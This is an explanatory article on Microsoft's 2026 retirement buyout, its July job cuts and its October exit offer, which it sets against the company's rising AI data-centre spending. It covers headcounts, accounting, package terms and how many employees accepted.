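# Microsoft's 2026 retirement buyout and job cuts during its AI build-out

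## Microsoft's workforce and AI spending before April 2026

In April 2026 Microsoft offered about 7% of its US employees money and benefits to retire, its first such offer. It cut about 4,800 jobs in July and made a second offer in October to about 60,000 people in four countries, while its spending on data centres for artificial intelligence (AI) rose steeply. Microsoft says it wants "the right talent in the right places" and does not plan to shrink much, but some economists see a wider shift among big technology companies towards fewer workers and more equipment, as John (2026) reports in *Microsoft's 60,000-person buyout offer hints at a future with fewer workers*.

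### Headcount from 2019 to 2025

Microsoft publishes its headcount of full-time employees once a year, as of 30 June, the last day of its fiscal year. Fiscal 2025 ran from 1 July 2024 to 30 June 2025, so an event in July 2025 falls in fiscal 2026.

Microsoft employed about 144,000 people, 85,000 of them in the United States, according to its annual filing for fiscal 2019. Six years later, it employed 228,000, with 125,000 in the US and 103,000 elsewhere, according to its fiscal 2025 filing. Its workforce grew 58% over that period, with slightly more of the increase outside the US.

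Most of Microsoft's headcount growth between June 2019 and June 2025 came in the first three years. Like other large technology companies, Microsoft hired very quickly during the pandemic to keep up with demand. Michigan Public (2023), a public radio broadcaster, reported that it had hired about 75,000 workers since 2019. That figure appears to be net growth after departures, since headcount rose by 77,000 between June 2019 and June 2022. In fiscal 2022 alone, headcount rose from 181,000 to 221,000. It was still 221,000 in June 2023, and it was 228,000 in both June 2024 and June 2025. The fiscal 2024 increase is weak evidence of recruiting, because headcount includes people who join through acquisitions, and Microsoft spent $69.1 billion on acquisitions and intangible assets that year.

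Most of Microsoft's workforce growth between 2019 and 2025 was in operations and in product research and development. Product research and development grew from 47,000 to 80,000 people. Operations, which covers customer support, consulting and running data centres, grew from 47,000 to 89,000. Some of the operations increase may be relabelling, since Microsoft mentioned data-centre staff in its description of the group in 2025 but not in 2019. Sales and marketing added only 6,000 people, and general administration added 3,000.

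### Layoffs before 2026

Microsoft had made several large rounds of layoffs before 2026, and the biggest was unrelated to AI. On 17 July 2014 Satya Nadella, who had become chief executive that February, told staff in *Starting to Evolve Our Organization and Culture* that the company would cut up to 18,000 jobs over the following year. About 12,500 of those jobs, including factory jobs, were in the phone business that Microsoft had agreed to buy from Nokia the previous September. Nadella said the other cuts were meant to simplify how the company worked and reduce layers of management.

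Microsoft made another large round of cuts after its pandemic hiring. In January 2023, Nadella (2023) announced in *Focusing on our short- and long-term opportunity* that the company would cut 10,000 jobs, under 5% of its staff, by the end of March. He wrote that costs had to come into line with revenue because customers who had spent heavily on digital services during the pandemic were now economising, and parts of the world were in recession or expecting one. He also described AI as the next major wave of computing and a reason to move capital and talent towards the areas with the best long-term prospects. Microsoft had therefore publicly described cutting in some areas to invest in others more than three years before its first buyout. In both memos, it also told staff that it would keep hiring in areas it considered strategic.

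In 2025 the cuts came more often:

- **January:** under 1% of staff, on grounds of performance.
- **13 May:** nearly 3% of staff, or about 6,000 people.
- **June:** at least 300 more.
- **2 July:** just under 4% of staff, or about 9,000 people.

The two large numbers are approximate. Microsoft gave no exact count in May (O'Brien, 2025, *Microsoft to lay off about 3 percent of its workforce*) and again declined to give one in July (O'Brien, 2025, *Microsoft announces another mass layoff, thousands of workers affected*), offering percentages instead. The figure of "about 9,000" is close to the company's upper limit of 4 per cent of 228,000 employees, which is 9,120. The January and June figures come from People Matters, a human-resources publication. Press totals for the year are usually 15,000 or a little more.

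A Microsoft spokesperson said the July 2025 cuts would streamline processes and reduce layers of management, a reason similar to the one the company gave in 2014. Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft Cuts 9,000 Workers in Second Wave of Major Layoffs* (2025) added that the company was trying to control costs while it spent more on AI. The same disagreement over Microsoft's reasons arose again with the 2026 offers.

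Microsoft's fiscal calendar explains the date of the July layoffs. They fell on the second day of fiscal 2026, and the company's executives often reorganise at the start of a fiscal year, according to People Matters' *Microsoft to lay off 9,000 employees*. The 2014 announcement also came in July.

Microsoft's headcount of 228,000 on 30 June 2025 is roughly its size before that year's layoffs took effect. The July cuts came after the count, and many of the employees cut in May may still have been included in it. In 2023 Microsoft gave US employees 60 days' notice before their jobs ended. If it did the same in 2025, someone notified on 13 May was still an employee on 30 June. The layoffs therefore mainly affected headcount in the following year, which ended with 223,000 employees.

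### Capital expenditure

Microsoft's capital expenditure, its spending on long-lasting assets such as land, buildings and servers, began to climb quickly in fiscal 2024, just as headcount levelled off. The table uses figures from Microsoft's filings; those for the years before fiscal 2023 come via HCAMag's *Microsoft offers to buy out 7% of its workforce*. The spending column shows cash paid for property and equipment.

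| Fiscal year | Revenue | Cash capital spending | Share of revenue | Headcount, 30 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $168.1bn | $20.6bn | 12% | 181,000 |
| 2022 | $198.3bn | $23.9bn | 12% | 221,000 |
| 2023 | $211.9bn | $28.1bn | 13% | 221,000 |
| 2024 | $245.1bn | $44.5bn | 18% | 228,000 |
| 2025 | $281.7bn | $64.6bn | 23% | 228,000 |

Microsoft's cash capital spending grew roughly in line with revenue through fiscal 2023. Over the next two years it more than doubled, while revenue grew by a third and headcount by 3%. This spending rose from about $114,000 per employee in fiscal 2021 to about $283,000 in fiscal 2025.

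Headcount does not fall in any year of the table, and the spending figures cover everything Microsoft paid for property and equipment, whether or not it was for AI. HCAMag, a trade publication for human-resources managers, therefore goes too far when it presents these numbers as AI investment rising while headcount falls. According to the call transcript published by Microsoft (2025), chief financial officer Amy Hood told investors that more than half of the spending in the last quarter of fiscal 2025 went on assets that should support revenue for 15 years or longer. She said most of the rest went on servers, some with general-purpose processors and some with the graphics chips used for most AI work.

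Cash also understates the build-out, because Microsoft leases a good deal of its data-centre capacity. Many of these contracts are finance leases, which accounting rules treat much like a purchase on credit: Microsoft records the full value of the asset when the lease begins and pays for it over many years. Its own capital expenditure figure includes them. For that last quarter Hood gave capital expenditure of $24.2 billion, of which $6.5 billion was finance leases, and cash payments of only $17.1 billion. News reports use both kinds of number, often without saying which. Over a full year the difference is large. Microsoft took on $3.1 billion of assets through finance leases in fiscal 2023, $11.6 billion in fiscal 2024 and $20.5 billion in fiscal 2025, which would bring the last year's total to about $85 billion. (That sum is an approximation, since payments and deliveries do not fall on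 the same dates.)

### How salaries and data centres reach the accounts

Salaries and servers both use cash when Microsoft pays for them, but they reduce its profit on different schedules. Microsoft charges most salaries against profit in the year it pays them. A small exception is that it can spread some software-development costs over several years if they arise shortly before a product's release. It spreads the cost of a data centre, excluding land, over the asset's useful life in equal yearly charges called depreciation. Microsoft generally assumes a useful life of two to six years for computer equipment and five to 15 years for buildings.

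Suppose a company spends $100 million a year on a group of engineers, then decides to spend that money on servers that last five years instead. Its cash position in the first year is the same either way, but its profit is $80 million higher, because the salaries would have cost $100 million and the servers add only $20 million in depreciation. If the company buys another $100 million of servers every year, depreciation rises to $40 million in the second year, $60 million in the third, and $100 million by the fifth, when reported profit is no higher than if it had kept paying the engineers.

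Microsoft was in the early part of that curve in fiscal 2025. Depreciation, amortisation (the equivalent charge for intangible assets) and some smaller items together rose from $13.9 billion in fiscal 2023 to $34.2 billion in fiscal 2025. At the end of June 2025, Microsoft had $205 billion of property and equipment on its balance sheet, and nearly all of that, apart from the land, will be charged as depreciation in future years.

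Microsoft counts most salaries as operating expenses, which cover research, sales and administration. It counts the cost of running data centres under cost of revenue, along with customer support and consulting. Subtracting both from revenue gives operating income, and operating margin is that income as a share of revenue. Microsoft warned investors in its fiscal 2025 filing that the cost of cloud and AI infrastructure was reducing its margins. Its overall operating margin still rose from about 42% in fiscal 2023 to about 46% in fiscal 2025, partly because operating expenses grew by 14% over those two years while revenue grew by 33%.

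Operating expenses came to $65.4 billion in fiscal 2025, almost the same as the year's cash capital spending. Two years earlier, they were twice that year's capital spending. These figures don't show how much Microsoft might save on payroll to offset spending on data centres, because operating expenses also include advertising, outside contractors and some depreciation, and exclude the pay of many support and consulting staff. Microsoft does not report total employee pay, but a new US accounting standard will require it to show the pay within each line of expenses, starting with its annual report for fiscal 2028.

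Cutting staff "to pay for AI" could therefore refer to either cash or profit. A dollar saved on salaries is a dollar of cash available for servers this year. To protect profit, however, the savings have to offset depreciation on data centres built one, two or five years ago, which keeps growing for some time after construction slows. Layoffs also cost money before they save any. Microsoft took a $1.2 billion charge for the 2023 round, though this covered severance pay, changes to its hardware range and office leases.

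### Buyouts and layoffs

A buyout is an offer of money and benefits to employees who agree to leave. The employer sets the terms and decides who is eligible, and each eligible employee chooses whether to accept. The employer can guess what share will accept, known as the take-up, but does not control it.

In a buyout, employees choose whether to leave, so the employer has less control over the result than in a layoff, where it picks the jobs to cut. Too few people may leave, or the wrong ones, and the company may have to refill some of the vacancies. The packages offered are often similar. The US employees Microsoft laid off in 2023 got six months of health cover and severance pay that Nadella described as above the market rate, and their stock awards continued to vest (become their property) for six months.

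Companies accept that uncertainty because a voluntary programme hurts the morale of remaining staff less and lowers the risk of unfair-dismissal lawsuits, according to HCAMag. It also looks better to outsiders.

HCAMag's chart of big technology job cuts includes the roughly 8,750 Microsoft employees eligible for the April 2026 buyout offer, alongside 16,000 jobs that Amazon eliminated and an estimated 30,000 at Oracle. HCAMag notes in a footnote that the Microsoft figure does not represent confirmed departures. Those employees had only received an offer, and none had accepted it on the day it was announced.

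## The April 2026 retirement offer

Microsoft announced its Voluntary Retirement Program on Thursday 23 April 2026, in a memo to staff from Amy Coleman, its chief people officer. Coleman wrote that many eligible employees had spent years or even decades at the company, and that she hoped they could take their next step "on their own terms, with generous company support". CNBC obtained a copy of the memo, and the Washington Examiner's *Microsoft offers early retirement buyout as company invests heavily in AI* quotes from it. Coleman explained who was eligible but not how much they would get, which employees had to wait until 7 May to learn.

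Most reports call the retirement offer the first in Microsoft's 51-year history. Wagner and Ford (2026), in *Meta, Microsoft look to trim workforces amid heavy AI spending*, cite an unnamed person familiar with the planning who told them that Microsoft had never done buyouts "of this scale", which leaves open whether it had done smaller ones.

Coleman used the same memo to announce changes to pay. Quartz reported that Microsoft would separate stock awards from bonuses, so that stock could go to people with a strong long-term record and would no longer depend on a single performance cycle. The number of pay options open to managers would also fall from nine to five, according to HCAMag. Quartz described this as a cut in "manager tiers", which looks like a mistake, because that would have been a drastic reorganisation and HCAMag's version fits better with the change to stock awards.

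### Who could accept

The offer was open to employees in the US at senior director level or below who had no sales incentive plan and whose age and years of service added up to at least 70. Microsoft ranks staff by numbered levels, and the highest eligible level was 67, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft employees learn details of voluntary retirement package*. International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Offers Older Workers Up to 39 Weeks' Pay* wrongly lists senior directors as ineligible.

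HCAMag gives the example of a 52-year-old with 18 years at the company. This person just qualifies, because their age and years of service add up to 70, the minimum.

Each year at Microsoft adds two to the total, one for age and one for service. A person who joins at age *a* and stays reaches a total of 70 after (70 − *a*) ÷ 2 years.

| Age on joining | Years of service needed | Age when first eligible |
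|---|---|---|
| 22 | 24 | 46 |
| 30 | 20 | 50 |
| 34 | 18 | 52 |
| 40 | 15 | 55 |
| 50 | 10 | 60 |

The youngest employees who qualified had joined straight from university and never left. GeekWire reported that some eligible employees complained that being told they qualified for "retirement" in their late 40s did not feel like a benefit.

"Retirement" was a loose name for the offer, since GeekWire found no apparent bar on taking another job afterwards. But Halverson reported in *Microsoft unveils details of buyout push, offers cash and healthcare*, a Seattle Times article, that Microsoft did not address the question in its message to staff. Halverson also noted that Microsoft had said in 2022 that it would stop enforcing noncompete clauses, which restrict work for rivals, for most of its US employees.

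Microsoft limited the offer to the US because it had designed the package around American conditions, especially health care, according to an internal document that Business Insider saw and International Business Times UK summarised. Many Americans under 65 get health insurance through an employer, so losing it can be a strong reason not to retire early.

### The package

The terms come from internal documents that several news outlets saw in May, and from Avier Advisors' *Microsoft's Voluntary Retirement Program* (2026), a guide by a financial advice firm with clients at Microsoft. The accounts agree on almost everything.

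**Cash.** Microsoft offered a lump sum of between eight and 39 weeks' base pay. For every six months of service, employees at level 64 and below got one week's pay, and those at levels 65 to 67, which are director posts, got two. Avier Advisors says employees entitled to an annual bonus would get it in their last pay cheque.

An employee at level 64 reached the 39-week ceiling after 19 and a half years, but a director reached it in just under ten. Directors with less service had to be over 60 to be eligible, so most directors who accepted probably got the maximum, whether they had worked at Microsoft for 12 years or 30. The eight-week minimum can hardly have mattered, because at level 64 and below it helped only people with less than four years' service, and they had to be over 66 to qualify.

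The offer included up to five years of medical, dental and vision cover. According to Avier Advisors, Microsoft pays the whole premium for the first 12 months, and leavers pay for themselves after that. For the next six months they are covered under COBRA, the US law that lets people stay on a former employer's health plan for a limited time. COBRA cover ends after 18 months in total, and the offer then lets them stay in the plan for up to 42 more months, until 1 July 2031 at the latest.

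Cover also ends early for anyone who becomes eligible for Medicare after 1 January 2027. Most Americans join this public insurance scheme at 65, so someone who left at 62 would get about three years of cover. Someone who left at 52 would lose it at 57, eight years before Medicare. The option to pay for cover is worth less than free cover, but it still helps, because these people would otherwise have to find other insurance after 18 months.

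**Stock.** Under the retirement offer, stock awards that had not yet vested kept vesting for six months after the employee left, or for 12 months if the employee had at least 24 years' service. (Avier Advisors gives the threshold as 25 years "or within one year of it", which comes to the same thing.)

Some older employees could keep much more of their unvested awards. Under Microsoft's retirement rule, employees who leave at 65 or older, or at 55 or older with at least 15 years' service, keep vesting on the original schedule in eligible awards they received more than a year before leaving. The retirement offer extended this to employees within a year of qualifying.

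Anyone aged at least 55 with at least 15 years' service had at least 70 points, enough for the retirement offer. But these people could have kept most of their stock by retiring normally, so they mainly gained the cash and health cover. A 54-year-old with 16 years' service gained far more, because leaving without the offer would have meant missing the age threshold for keeping that stock by a few months.

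At level 64, the 52-year-old in HCAMag's example would get 36 weeks' pay, a year of free health cover and six more months of stock vesting. At level 65, the formula gives 72 weeks' pay, but the maximum is 39. The employee is too young for the better stock terms at either level.

Avier Advisors judged the package more generous than Microsoft's usual layoff terms, mainly because of the health coverage. Microsoft has typically paid laid-off employees' premiums for six months, with no extension comparable to the five years in the retirement offer. The cash formula is similar, and the basic six months of vesting match what Microsoft gave the US employees it laid off in 2023. The retirement offer was therefore not much better than a layoff for an employee in their late 40s who could get insurance through a working spouse. It was worth most to people in their late 50s and early 60s.

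### The timetable

Employees had about a month to decide, then three more weeks to back out. The deadlines below come from Avier Advisors.

- **23 April:** Coleman announces the offer.
- **7 May:** eligible employees and their managers receive the details.
- **8 June:** last day to accept.
- **22 June:** last day to sign a separation agreement and release. In a release, an employee normally gives up legal claims against the employer, such as claims of age discrimination.
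- **29 June:** last day to withdraw a signed agreement.
- **1 July:** last day of work.
- **2 July:** employment formally ends.

Microsoft described the retirement offer as a one-time programme. International Business Times UK reported that the internal document contained no assurance of a similar offer in future, so undecided employees had little reason to wait for a better one. Microsoft made the larger exit offer less than six months later.

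Microsoft's headcount fell by 5,000 in a year, to 223,000, and its US headcount fell by 4,000, to 121,000, according to its fiscal 2026 annual report. Those figures are from 30 June, when everyone who had accepted the retirement offer still worked there. Neither fall includes the people who left under the offer on 2 July, whose departures will first be reflected in the June 2027 figure.

Microsoft charged the programme against profit in the quarter that ended on 30 June, the last of fiscal 2026. The cash cost and the savings fall in fiscal 2027, because Microsoft was due to pay the lump sums within 30 days of 2 July and stopped paying these employees' salaries at the same time. On the April earnings call, chief financial officer Amy Hood told analysts that headcount would fall over fiscal 2027, according to Microsoft's transcript.

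### What the 7% figure means

Bloomberg's *Microsoft Offers Buyouts to About 7% of US Workers* (2026) reported that about 7% of the company's US employees would be eligible for the buyout announced in April. Some accounts incorrectly describe the announcement as a plan to cut 7% of Microsoft's entire workforce.

The 7% applies only to Microsoft's US employees, and nearly half of its staff work elsewhere. Microsoft employed 125,000 people in the US in June 2025, and 7% of that is 8,750, the figure Bloomberg gave, while 7% of its 228,000 employees worldwide would be about 16,000. HCAMag left "US" out of its headline, which has Microsoft offering to buy out "7% of its workforce", but its article gives the correct number.

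Treating everyone eligible as a departure is the bigger error, since Microsoft later reported take-up of only "more than 30%".

| | People | Share of US staff | Share of all staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible for the retirement offer | 8,750 | 7.0% | 3.8% |
| Leaving at 30% take-up | about 2,600 | 2.1% | 1.2% |
| Leaving at one-third take-up | about 2,900 | 2.3% | 1.3% |
| A cut of 7% of all staff, as misread | about 16,000 | – | 7.0% |

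A reader who took the 7% as a worldwide job cut would therefore have overestimated the departures about sixfold.

Bloomberg estimated the 8,750 figure by multiplying a percentage from an unnamed person by a headcount that was ten months old. If the true share was between 6.5% and 7.5%, about 8,100 to 9,400 employees were eligible. A Benzinga article carried by Webull, a trading platform, cites Business Insider for a figure of about 9,000.

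The confusion may have started because Meta, the owner of Facebook, announced on the same day that it would lay off 10% of its workers, or roughly 8,000 people. Wagner and Ford covered both companies in one article under a headline about trimming workforces. Microsoft's figure was similar, but it counted the people who were offered the buyout, not jobs the company had decided to cut.

Some of the mistaken accounts also attribute the 7% cut to a "workforce optimisation" plan and credit the phrase to Bloomberg or Microsoft. No Bloomberg or Microsoft page appears to use it, and it isn't in Wagner and Ford's report, Coleman's July message to staff, or Hood's remarks about the programme. The nearest match is in Procurement Magazine's *Microsoft Cuts 9,000 Jobs as it Seeks to Reduce Costs*, an article on the July 2025 layoffs, written nine months before the retirement offer. The magazine wrote,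 in its own words, that major technology firms in general were balancing AI investment "alongside workforce optimisation".

### How many accepted

More than 30% of eligible employees chose to take part, Coleman wrote in *The latest in our company transformation*, the 6 July message in which she also announced that month's layoffs. Microsoft has not published an exact number. Bloomberg estimated that 8,750 employees were eligible, and 30% of that is 2,625, so the true figure is probably somewhat higher. Business Insider reported, according to Benzinga, that roughly one-third of about 9,000 eligible employees took part, or about 3,000 people.

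The same account quotes one person familiar with the matter as saying that the acceptances reduced the need for deeper layoffs. Coleman also listed the retirement offer among the ways Microsoft had tried to avoid eliminating jobs, and wrote that the company would keep exploring similar approaches. Neither said how many layoffs the offer had avoided. Some of the 2,600 or more who left would presumably have retired or changed jobs within a year or two anyway, so for them the offer mostly brought the date forward.

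### What it cost

Hood told analysts on 29 April to expect roughly $900 million in one-time costs, with $350 million in cost of revenue and $550 million in operating expenses. Cost of revenue, which includes the pay of many operations staff, made up 39% of the expected charge. Operations also made up 39% of Microsoft's worldwide headcount in June 2025. The comparison is rough because pay differs between the groups and the retirement offer was limited to the US, but it does not suggest that Microsoft expected mainly engineers to leave.

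GeekWire pointed out that $900 million is roughly one day of Microsoft's revenue. It is about 2% of the more than $40 billion in capital expenditure that Hood forecast for the same quarter.

Dividing $900 million by the 8,750 people eligible gives about $103,000 each. This is what Microsoft expected to spend per person offered the buyout, including those who would decline and cost nothing, so it is lower than the expected cost of an average package. If Microsoft expected that package to cost $300,000, it was planning for about 34% of eligible employees to accept, compared with 51% if it expected $200,000. GeekWire noted that the company had not disclosed its assumption.

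Dividing the same $900 million by the 2,625 people who would have left at 30% take-up gives about $343,000 each. This is closer to the cost of a real package, but it's best treated as an upper limit because more than 30% accepted and Microsoft spent less than it had planned. If 3,000 people left, as the Business Insider figures imply, the limit falls to $300,000. The average also covers more than cash. An employee on a base salary of $200,000 who got the full 39 weeks would receive $150,000, and Microsoft would also pay health premiums and any cost of the continued vesting.

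Microsoft said the final charge was lower than expected but did not say by how much. Hood mentioned it on the July earnings call (Microsoft, 2026), and the earnings release has the same wording (Microsoft, 2026). The discussion of results in the fiscal 2026 annual report also gives no figure, and does not list the programme among the reasons operating expenses rose that year.

A lower charge could mean that fewer people accepted than Microsoft had planned for, or that those who accepted cost less than expected because they had lower salaries or shorter service. Without the company's original assumption, it is unclear whether take-up of "more than 30%" was a disappointment or about what it wanted.

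The July figures aren't enough to work out the final charge. Hood said several unexpected items had together added 27 cents to earnings per share, or about $2 billion after tax. The largest was a $3.2 billion gain on Microsoft's investment in the AI company Anthropic, worth perhaps $2.6 billion after tax. The remaining items must therefore have reduced profit by a net $0.6 billion or so. They include both the saving on the retirement offer and the cost of severance and write-downs at Xbox, and Hood did not give an amount for the saving or the Xbox costs.

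## The July job cuts and the October exit offer

Microsoft announced about 4,800 layoffs, or 2.1% of its workforce, on Monday 6 July 2026, four days after employment formally ended for those who had taken the retirement offer. On 1 July, Stanciuc (2026), in *Microsoft plans to cut under 2.5% of its workforce*, summarised a Business Insider report that Microsoft would cut less than 2.5% of its staff, in sales, consulting and Xbox, as soon as the following week.

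### Where the layoffs fell

Coleman told staff that most of the cuts were in the commercial business, which sells to companies and other organisations, and in Xbox, the video-game division. She did not say how many jobs each lost. Herrera wrote in *Microsoft offers buyouts to nearly 30% of workforce in ongoing AI shift* (2026) that most of Microsoft's recent cuts were in Xbox. An Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Microsoft offers quarter of global workforce voluntary buyouts* (2026), mentions only "a large number" of Xbox workers.

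Coleman linked the cuts in the commercial business to Frontier Company, a unit Microsoft had announced the week before. The unit places Microsoft engineers with customers to help them get new technology running sooner. Microsoft was therefore cutting commercial jobs while placing more technical staff with customers. Coleman wrote that AI was not replacing the eliminated roles.

Xbox's new head, Asha Sharma, had said in June that the business needed a "reset", according to Soni, who covered the layoffs for Reuters. The July changes also included moving four game studios to new management, and Coleman said this was meant to preserve their intellectual property and current projects. She did not name the studios or their new managers, or say whether the 4,800 included any of their staff. If the studios leave Microsoft altogether, its headcount will fall by more than the number of layoffs.

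Microsoft had also moved more than 4,000 employees into new roles over the previous year. That total includes 500 in July, or about one for every ten of the 4,800 jobs it cut that month. Coleman described these moves as a way to avoid layoffs, though she did not say how many of the 4,000 would otherwise have lost their jobs.

She also told staff to expect more changes, and wrote that other parts of the business would need to make similar ones.

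### Whether the retirement offer reduced the layoffs

The retirement offer probably reduced the number of layoffs in July, as Business Insider's unnamed source said, though nobody has published an estimate of the effect. Millward (2026) writes in *Microsoft Confirms About 60,000 Employees Eligible For Voluntary Exit Offer* that GeekWire reported the same. Microsoft had time to take the departures into account, because the last day to withdraw from the offer was 29 June, a week before it announced the layoffs.

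The size of the cuts is consistent with this. Between 2,600 and 3,000 people took the retirement offer, so roughly 7,400 to 7,800 employees left Microsoft in early July through the offer and the job cuts combined. That is fewer than the 9,000 or so it laid off in July 2025, but Microsoft may have wanted a smaller round anyway. Business Insider's "under 2.5%" does not settle the question either, because it was only an upper limit and Microsoft already knew by then who was retiring.

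The offer cannot have helped every part of the company equally. It excluded employees with sales incentive plans, so it created no vacancies among them, even though Business Insider had named sales among the areas facing cuts. It was also limited to the US. When a director on a finance team near Seattle retires, Microsoft saves a salary, but that does little for a game developer in another country whose project has ended.

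### Who can take the exit offer

On Monday 26 October, two days before its quarterly results, Microsoft made its second buyout offer of the year. Coleman announced the Voluntary Exit Offer in a memo to staff, and the company confirmed to several news outlets that about 60,000 people were eligible. That is 27% of the 223,000 employees it had at the end of June. Headlines rounded the share to "a quarter" or "nearly 30%".

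The exit offer covers employees in the US, the UK, Canada and India at level 70 or below. The April offer stopped at level 67. Microsoft's levels start at 59 for new recruits, according to John. *Microsoft buyouts* (Stan, 2026) explains that level 70 includes general managers and some people with vice-president titles, but not corporate vice presidents.

Unlike the retirement offer, the October offer has no minimum age or length of service, and Microsoft says performance is not a factor. The head of each organisation within Microsoft decided whether its staff could take part, according to OPB's *Microsoft offers voluntary buyouts to a quarter of its workforce* (2026). Two people at the same level with the same length of service can therefore be treated differently if they work in different divisions. Coleman wrote that the choice depended on each business's priorities, customer commitments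 and staffing needs.

Microsoft has not published a list of participating teams, so the details come mainly from unnamed sources. John reported that Reuters' source named Copilot (Microsoft's AI assistant), AI experiences, Windows + Devices, Xbox, finance and human resources as included. The Verge's similar list, summarised by Stan, also had CoreAI, which builds AI tools for software developers. Both outlets reported that security and marketing were excluded. Reuters also listed the commercial business as excluded, and The Verge also listed quantum computing as excluded.

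Microsoft's own statements are less sweeping. The company said that its sales organisation and some engineering groups and corporate functions were not taking part. A spokesperson said that "some" data-centre, sales and marketing employees were not eligible. Some marketing employees may therefore have been eligible, and it is unclear whether most data-centre staff were.

John reads the list as a rough guide to where Microsoft wants to keep people, which is in running data centres, selling to businesses and protecting customers' security. But he points out that the exit offer also went to some of the teams building its AI products. Leaving the commercial business out of the offer does not mean that its jobs were safe either, since Microsoft had cut jobs there in July. Xbox staff also faced layoffs in July, and received the exit offer less than four months later.

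The number of people eligible in each country is also unknown. Sky News reported that Microsoft employs about 6,000 people in the UK, but the company's UK press office would not say how many of them would get the offer (Ingham, 2026, *Microsoft staff have until 9 December to decide on exit offer*).

### What it pays and when it closes

Microsoft says the package is equivalent to the standard severance it gives laid-off employees. The terms vary with each country's labour laws. In the US they include pay, continued stock vesting, health cover for a fixed period and help finding a new job. Employees received their individual terms privately.

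Avier Advisors gives the most detailed public account of the US terms, which Ingham summarised. The offer pays two weeks of base salary for every six months of service, with a minimum of eight weeks and a maximum of 39. Stock awards keep vesting for 12 months, and employees who leave get four months of career coaching. Microsoft will not rehire them for two years.

At two weeks' pay for every six months of service, an employee with five years' service and a salary of $150,000 would get 20 weeks' pay, or about $58,000. That would replace their salary until about 20 May. Junior staff may get less. Stan reported that pay depends on level as well as service, and the retirement offer gave only one week for every six months at level 64 and below. At that rate, the same employee would get about $29,000, enough to replace their salary until the second week of March.

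Accounts of the deadline differ slightly. Coleman's memo gave no closing date, and reports in October said employees had until the first week of December to decide. According to Avier Advisors' timeline, they must sign a separation agreement by 11.59pm Pacific time on 9 December and then have seven days to change their minds. Both dates could be correct if Microsoft set one for accepting and a later one for signing, as it did in the spring. The timeline does not specify whether the dates are the same in all four countries. Those who accept leave on 31 December.

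### How the two buyouts compare

The pay, health and stock terms in this table are for US employees.

| | Retirement offer (April) | Exit offer (October) |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible | About 8,750 people in the US | About 60,000 people in four countries |
| Main conditions | Level 67 or below; age plus service of at least 70 | Level 70 or below; in a participating team |
| Pay | 8 to 39 weeks | 8 to 39 weeks |
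| Health cover | Up to five years, the first free | A fixed period, with no five-year option |
| Stock vesting | 6 months, or 12 with long service; longer for some near retirement | 12 months |
| Take-up | More than 30% | Forecast: under 5% |

Press reports generally describe the spring retirement offer as more generous than the October exit offer, which is true of health cover. Kanchwala, in *What Are The Details Of The Voluntary Exit Package*, notes that the exit offer lacks the retirement offer's extended cover. If the exit offer follows the standard layoff package that Avier Advisors described, Microsoft will pay health premiums for six months, half as long as under the retirement offer.

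The exit offer's stock terms, though, look better for many people. It gives everyone 12 months of vesting, if Avier Advisors' figures apply at every level, while the April retirement offer gave most people six. The main exception is people close to Microsoft's age and service threshold for retirement, who could keep far more of their stock under the April offer. Twelve months is also twice what Microsoft gave the US employees it laid off in 2023, so either its standard severance has improved since then or the figure applies only to some staff.

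The spring terms were therefore more valuable mainly for people close to retirement. Several more years in a company health plan would be worth much less to a 35-year-old who expects insurance from their next employer.

### How many people may accept

Microsoft expects fewer than 5% of those eligible to accept. A spokesperson told John that similar programmes elsewhere in the industry had take-up of about 3% to 5%. Among 60,000 people, that would be 1,800 to 3,000 departures. Hood told staff that she expected "very few people" to take the offer, because of the opportunities for growth at Microsoft.

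A much larger estimate by Millward, in circulation on the day of the announcement, was that 18,000 people would leave if take-up matched the spring programme's rate of about 30%. That would be 8% of Microsoft's workforce and as many jobs as the company said it would cut in 2014, in its largest round of layoffs. The lower estimate, one-sixth as large, is much more plausible.

The spring rate came from an unusual group of long-serving employees, mostly in their late 40s or older. Many could afford to stop working, or planned to within a few years, and the buyout paid them to do it sooner. Most people eligible for the October exit offer probably still need a salary, so if they accepted they would have to find another job, and they could not return to Microsoft for two years.

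About 6,000 people declined the retirement offer in the spring. Some of them may be eligible for the October offer if their teams are taking part. They have already refused an offer with better health cover, so they are no more likely to accept this one unless their circumstances have changed or they value its longer stock vesting.

The exit offer also gives employees who fear a layoff little reason to leave. The package matches standard severance, so if Microsoft keeps its severance terms, someone who stays and is later laid off should get about the same money, plus their salary in the meantime. The retirement offer was better than a layoff package, so an eligible employee who waited risked getting less.

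Employees who were about to leave anyway gain the most from the buyout. Someone who already has a job offer from another company can collect several weeks' pay and keep a year's worth of vesting stock. If even 5% of the eligible group would have resigned during 2027 without a buyout, that would be 3,000 people. Even if take-up reaches the top of Microsoft's range, the company could therefore be paying mostly for departures that would have happened anyway.

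Microsoft's forecast deserves some caution. The company has a reason to give a low number, since announcing that it expected thousands more departures could unsettle the teams it wants to keep. It also overestimated the cost of the retirement offer, which suggests it cannot predict these programmes precisely. But take-up would have to be twice the forecast maximum to reach even 6,000 people.

If just under 3,000 people accept the exit offer, about as many people will leave as did under the retirement offer, from a group nearly seven times as large. The two buyouts and the July layoffs would then have removed between 10,000 and 11,000 people, or a little under 5% of the June 2026 workforce. Microsoft laid off at least 15,000 people in 2025.

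The offer was still open on 6 December, and Microsoft had not said how many people had accepted. Two days earlier, *Microsoft offers exit packages to 60,000 employees* (Devadasan, 2026) reported only the company's forecast and mentioned no new layoffs. The June 2027 headcount will be the first to reflect the retirements, the July layoffs and any exits in December, along with any hiring in the meantime.

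## Microsoft's own explanation

Microsoft has explained its buyouts and layoffs piecemeal since April 2026, in staff memos, on earnings calls and through a spokesperson. In broad terms, it says that the technology it sells and the way customers pay for it are changing quickly, so it needs different skills in different places and teams that work faster. It says it would rather pay employees who are already thinking of leaving to go than lay off more people. It also says it is moving others into the work that is growing, so the company need not end up much smaller.

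In April, Microsoft declined to comment on the buyouts, Fortune (2026) reported. By July, it was publishing Coleman's messages on its blog. She wrote that when she became chief people officer, she had promised to communicate more openly and explain the reasons for decisions.

### A supported choice

Coleman presented the April retirement offer as a way for long-serving employees to leave on their own terms. On 26 October she made a similar case for the exit offer, calling it "a new choice" for people "who may be considering a future outside the company", according to Tech Times UK's *Microsoft Gives 60,000 Staff Chance to Walk Away With Cash* (2026). Millward reported that she also wrote that the exit offer built on lessons from the retirement offer, and that Microsoft would learn from the exit offer too.

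The best evidence for this part of the case is that more than 30% of eligible employees voluntarily took the retirement offer. Microsoft also says buyouts spare other people from layoffs, as Coleman told staff in July.

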